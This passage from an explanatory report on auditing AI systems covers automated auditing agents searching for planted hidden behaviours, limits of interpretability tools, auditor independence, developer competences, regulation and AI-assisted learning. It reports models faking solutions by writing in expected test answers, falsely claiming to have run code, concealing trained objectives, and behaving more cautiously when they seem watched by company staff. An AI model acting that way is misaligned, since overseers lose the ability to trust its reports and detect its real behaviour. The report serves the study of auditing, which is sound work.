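| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

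The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. Some interpretability tools helped with particular behaviours. For instance, the agent recognised one model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with sparse autoencoders. But two of the tools that only write prompts raised this to 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, for three reasons:

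- **The agent didn't use the tool enough.** When it could have the model continue raw text but had no helper to write the prompts, it never tried this in two thirds of its attempts.
- **The tool distracted it.** After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone.
- **It didn't understand the evidence.** One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

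Developers make similar mistakes with charts, so an auditing tool needs testing with the people or agents who will use it. A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### When does looking inside help?

How useful a tool seems depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on average.

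Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, tools that read activations exposed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's ordinary training than when they added them afterwards. Tests on planted behaviours may therefore make interpretability tools look better than they would in a real audit.

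Behaviours that arise naturally may be even harder to audit. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept the prompt never mentioned, which gives an auditor an obvious clue. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. They also reviewed four published cases in which translated activations had explained a model's behaviour, including one in which Claude answered in the wrong language. They report that Claude Opus could guess the explanation in each case from a description of the behaviour alone.

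Access to the weights seems more useful when auditors can also train the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train only a small part of a model, or of an add-on to it, on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't.

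Kane and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that occasionally claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the add-on's parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours the model had never shown, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. An auditor can use the method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but has to suspect the right behaviour first. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

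Shenoy and colleagues train an add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. They plant known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a base model, then train one add-on to make all the copies report them. In their results, an agent using the add-on succeeded on 59% of attempts in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads or changes activations. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

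With the add-on, the replica of Marks and colleagues' model also reported 16 of its 52 planted habits, up from two without it. But it never stated the objective behind them, which an auditor would most want to know.

### Can independent auditors keep pace?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of more capable models, and proposed that outside evaluators working inside the companies verify the slowdown. Krywko reports that Chiodo called the plan "extremely naive". Chiodo expects evaluators who share an office and social life with a company's staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

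Even a fully independent evaluator might not see a model's normal behaviour. In August, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that advanced models respond differently depending on who they are told the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An evaluator who works inside a company and appears to be an employee might therefore see safer behaviour than a customer would. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

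Chiodo would sample what a model does when it shows no sign of detecting that it is being watched. Steinhardt replies that this doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. An audit probably needs both tests and samples from real use, since tests can cover dangers that have not yet occurred, and the samples can show whether the tests were realistic.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't check work that none of its members understands. AI agents could take over some of the auditing, but in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment a person still had to find much of the evidence.

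*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper recommends that the leading companies aim for the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and make them less reliant on the companies' own statements. To protect auditors' independence, it recommends disclosing financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from more auditing, but these contributors are open about how little current audits can guarantee.

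Auditors can probably keep up with a lender that retrains its model once a year. The evidence so far suggests that auditors of the most advanced language models can catch obvious misbehaviour but can't reliably detect a model trained to hide it.

### Who acts on an audit?

Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information, which leads to accountability only if regulators, courts, campaigners and others understand and use it. Independent audits have often prompted action, and *Outsider Oversight* credits them with lawsuits, congressional hearings, and decisions by companies to suspend or redesign their systems. But it also notes that policy proposals tend to focus on internal audits, which the companies pay for and control.

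The audit of the loan model gives the lender a reason to retrain it without the closure-year loans, and gives a regulator figures to ask about. It could also help a refused applicant from South who recently changed jobs to contest the decision. But if the report goes only to the lender, and the lender keeps the model, that applicant will never learn about the problem.

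## What must a developer know, and how is it learned?

The auditor of the loan model had to know that 150 borrowers are too few to judge a district by, that SHAP can only suggest a cause, and that one retraining proves little. Experiments show that many developers lack some of this knowledge. Evidence about the rest comes mainly from what practitioners say about their work. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists or machine learning engineers, at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport.

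### Five competences

Five competences seem most important. Each task below uses the lender's model, with invented numbers, and could show whether someone has the competence.

| Competence | Task | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the data and its faults | A tester deletes the debts of 300 borrowers who defaulted and fills in the average, €9,400. The developer sees the model's debt curve, which dips sharply at that amount, and must find out why | Experiments |
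| Understanding the statistics behind a tool | SHAP gives an applicant from North 6 points for postcode. The developer must say whether moving to South would cost the applicant 6 points | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Designing a test that could refute an explanation | SHAP suggests that the model refused people because they had recently changed jobs. Before running anything, the developer must write down which results would show that this is wrong | Mostly expert opinion |
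| Domain knowledge | The model rates self-employed borrowers as unusually safe. Someone must suggest why, and say which records would settle it | One medical case, and interviews |
| Reporting limits to non-specialists | The developer writes a page on when not to rely on the score. Loan officers read it, then pick out the unreliable scores among 20 applications | Interviews and expert opinion |

The evidence is strongest that developers need to know their data. In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 exercise, data scientists noticed the faults hidden in the data only a quarter of the times they could have. A developer who sees the dip at €9,400 should count the borrowers who owe exactly that amount rather than invent a reason for the dip.

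A SHAP value doesn't show how moving to the other postcode would change the model's output. To find that, the developer has to rerun the model with the other postcode. A principal data scientist at a financial company told Hong and colleagues that LIME gave very different results on each run, depending on the random seed. Anyone who reruns the tool can notice this, but understanding that the variation comes from LIME's random sampling, and that a larger sample may reduce it, requires some knowledge of statistics.

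The auditor of the loan model already ran a suitable test for the recent job changes. The task also requires the developer to say beforehand which results would count against the explanation, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed worked in a similar way, building test cases for which they knew how the model should behave and looking for cases where it might not. A check that no result could fail can't catch faults, but the interviews don't show whether this habit catches more of them.

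The asthma rule is the best evidence that developers need domain knowledge, because only people who knew how hospitals treated those patients could explain it. At the lender, an experienced loan officer would remember that self-employed applicants once needed a guarantor, but a new developer probably wouldn't know this.

The case for reporting skills is that practitioners can struggle to tell what their colleagues don't know. Several interviewees had this difficulty, and two called it the "curse of knowledge". The task in the table therefore tests the page's readers, because the author is badly placed to judge whether the page is clear.

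### Builders, breakers and consumers

Few people are good at all five, and companies rarely expect them to be. Hong and colleagues found that three groups share the work of understanding a model. Builders design and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, who may know little about machine learning, look for its shortcomings. They include domain experts, product managers and auditors. Consumers, such as doctors and bank staff, use the output. One person can belong to more than one group. Refused applicants belong to none of them, although they have the most to lose from a mistake.

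Breakers often contribute before a model exists. The principal data scientist who distrusted LIME began projects by asking business colleagues what they thought drove the outcome, then went through the available inputs with them. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors jointly write a paper that explains each input and why using it is legal.

Developers can also build breakers' knowledge into the model. A head of machine learning described turning people's expectations into fixed constraints, such as a guarantee that better grades never lower a student's score. The lender could likewise require that more debt never raises a score, so its boosted trees could never approve someone because they had borrowed another €300.

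Consumers know which information they can act on. A data scientist in healthcare learned from doctors that they always look at the same five things, and that a ranking of 200 inputs would not help them.

People can miss faults that fall between two jobs. One interviewee described asking a data scientist to check a model's settings before connecting it to the company's systems, and being told to reuse the old ones. When something later went wrong, it was hard to work out whether the model or the surrounding software had caused the problem.

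These accounts come mainly from builders, whom the researchers found through acquaintances and recommendations. Breakers and consumers might describe the arrangement less favourably. The interviews also predate today's language models.

Competence therefore belongs partly to the team, but the members can't divide all of it among themselves. Suppose a data engineer at the lender knows that someone filled in 300 missing debts, and a developer sees the dip at €9,400. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but they will find the fault only if the developer thinks the dip is odd enough to ask about. Each member needs to know enough about the others' work to recognise when to ask them something. The lender could test this by giving the tasks to the whole team as well as to individuals.

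### What does training achieve?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave ten practitioners a tutorial of about 40 minutes on a new explanation tool, then asked them questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. The tool was based on "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly a piece of information favours one possibility over another:

log(odds after the evidence) = log(odds before) + weight of evidence

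Suppose that 1% of loan applications are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a mismatch between an applicant's documents is 20 times as common in fraudulent applications as in honest ones. The weight of evidence from a mismatch is log 20, which is strong, but it raises the odds only to 20 to 99, or a 17% chance of fraud. A developer who ignores the odds before the evidence, known as the prior, will think most applicants with mismatched documents are frauds, when about five in six are honest.

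Seven of the ten participants struggled with priors. They spent an average of a third of their tutorial time on priors, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly. Participants could still answer questions where priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed the probabilities. Seven accurately explained how the model had ruled out the other categories. Two gave wrong answers after confusing negative evidence with a negative input value.

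A well-designed display can therefore make up for some gaps in statistical knowledge. But these questions asked people to interpret explanations of a model's predictions, which is easier than noticing a fault that nobody has mentioned. In Kaur and colleagues' exercise, a short tutorial wasn't enough to prepare people to notice such faults.

People who spent longer on the tutorial, including some with little machine learning experience, tended to give better answers. The tutorial may have helped them, or they may have been careful people who took longer over everything. With ten participants and no untrained comparison group, the study can't separate the two explanations. A stronger test would randomly assign developers to the training or to ordinary documentation, then ask all of them to find planted faults a month later.

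### What do laws, standards and certificates demand?

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act deals with "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The original text, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. The current text, in force since July 2026, is weaker. *AI literacy*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes it as requiring "measures to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

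Employers must still take account of what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. A general talk about chatbots would be poor training for loan officers who rely on a credit score. But the law does not require a particular course, exam or certificate. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records of any training, and warns that a lack of literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. Compliance with Article 4 therefore shows that an employer made an effort, but it is almost no evidence that a given developer could audit a model.

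The requirements for professional auditors are more specific. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published with its sister organisation IEC, covers the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
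- at least 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years

The standard also requires every auditor to understand basic AI concepts and the principles of auditing, but knowledge of algorithms, data quality and bias can be spread across the team. A note explains that one person may not have all the necessary competences.

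Most of these criteria measure time spent, which is an indirect sign of skill. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, experience helped only somewhat. The requirement to gain experience under a more experienced auditor, who evaluates the work, is probably more informative, but the competence clauses don't require anyone to find a fault in a model.

The certificate isn't evidence that a product is sound either, and it must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. If the lender's process for approving models compares only their overall accuracy, the lender could run it well and still approve the model that wrongly refuses 25% of reliable borrowers from South. A good auditor might notice this weakness, but wouldn't necessarily test the model.

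According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it is unclear which combination of skills people need to work in AI assurance, which includes auditing and other ways of checking that AI systems can be trusted. Companies in the field reported trouble finding staff with the full range of skills. The government considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was not yet mature enough for the other two options.

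In June 2026 the British government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT. In its first year the consortium is to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners. In September techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reported in *One year on* (2026) that this work was under way but no framework had yet been agreed. BCS could benefit from a new registered profession, so someone other than BCS should check whether registration improves audits.

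People can already buy certificates in AI assurance. The UK government found their quality difficult to establish, and noted that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. An employer therefore can't easily tell the good certificates from the bad. One way to test a certificate would be to plant several faults in a model and give it to certificate holders and to equally experienced people without the certificate. If the holders don't find more of the faults, an employer learns nothing from the certificate beyond what is already on their CVs.

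### Learning with an AI assistant

Developers increasingly use AI to write the code that builds and tests their models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how such assistance affects learning through a randomised experiment with 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could write complete solutions.

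Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and explaining errors), but not writing code.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The paper describes this gap as 17%, and Anthropic gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

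The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think solving these errors taught people how the library works. The results fit this explanation, but they had not planned in advance to compare the types of question.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

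| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
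| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. The two who scored 86% may have been unusually able or curious, so the table doesn't prove that their method would work for others.

The experiment lasted about an hour and covered a single library, so it can't show what happens over years of work. The assistant also ran on an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect users to learn even less when an agent does the whole task, because it leaves them less to think about. Both did this work through Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had little to gain from the result.

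Other recent work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles without AI, then with simulated AI help available, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker to begin with, though people also used help more when it was made cheaper. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said that junior developers learn less deeply with AI. Some set themselves rules to guard against this, such as never using a function without knowing what it was for.

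### Do developers now need to know less?

One view is that developers can leave the details to AI and concentrate on what a system should do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI had made possible for them, and 37% described work they could not do before. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code writing out of their quiz because a search or an AI assistant can easily correct mistakes in syntax, the formal rules of a programming language. AI agents can also do some of the checking, as the experiments with automated auditors show.

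The opposing view is that developers need more knowledge, because they have to check work they didn't do. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to people. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, junior developers had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax and implementation. They still asked about business rules and the overall design of the software, which gives some idea of what judging the work involves.

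A developer needs to know that a model should be tested on data that wasn't used to train it. Suppose the lender's developer asks an AI assistant for a program that compares the rates of wrongful refusal in the two districts. The program runs without errors and reports 3% for North and 5% for South, a difference within the auditor's 3-point limit. But it has tested the model on the borrowers used to train it. On other borrowers, the rates are 10% and 25%.

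To catch this, the developer needs to know that a model must be tested on new records, but doesn't need to remember any Python syntax. The developer could ask which records the program used and check the answer in the code. The developer could also shuffle the repayment results among the borrowers, so that there is no real pattern to learn, then retrain the model and measure its accuracy with the same program. If the program is sound, the model should do no better than guessing. This program would probably still report good accuracy, because boosted trees can memorise many of the shuffled results.

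Developers probably need to know less about syntax, but not less about data, statistics and test design. It is less clear whether they can learn these subjects without writing much code themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who typed out an AI assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing alone seems to teach little, though working through errors may teach more.

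An employer can't judge this from finished work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest site, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but acquire different levels of skill. The lender could let its developers use AI for everyday work and occasionally test whether they can find planted faults without it. Someone would have to supervise the test, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so even after a stricter warning.
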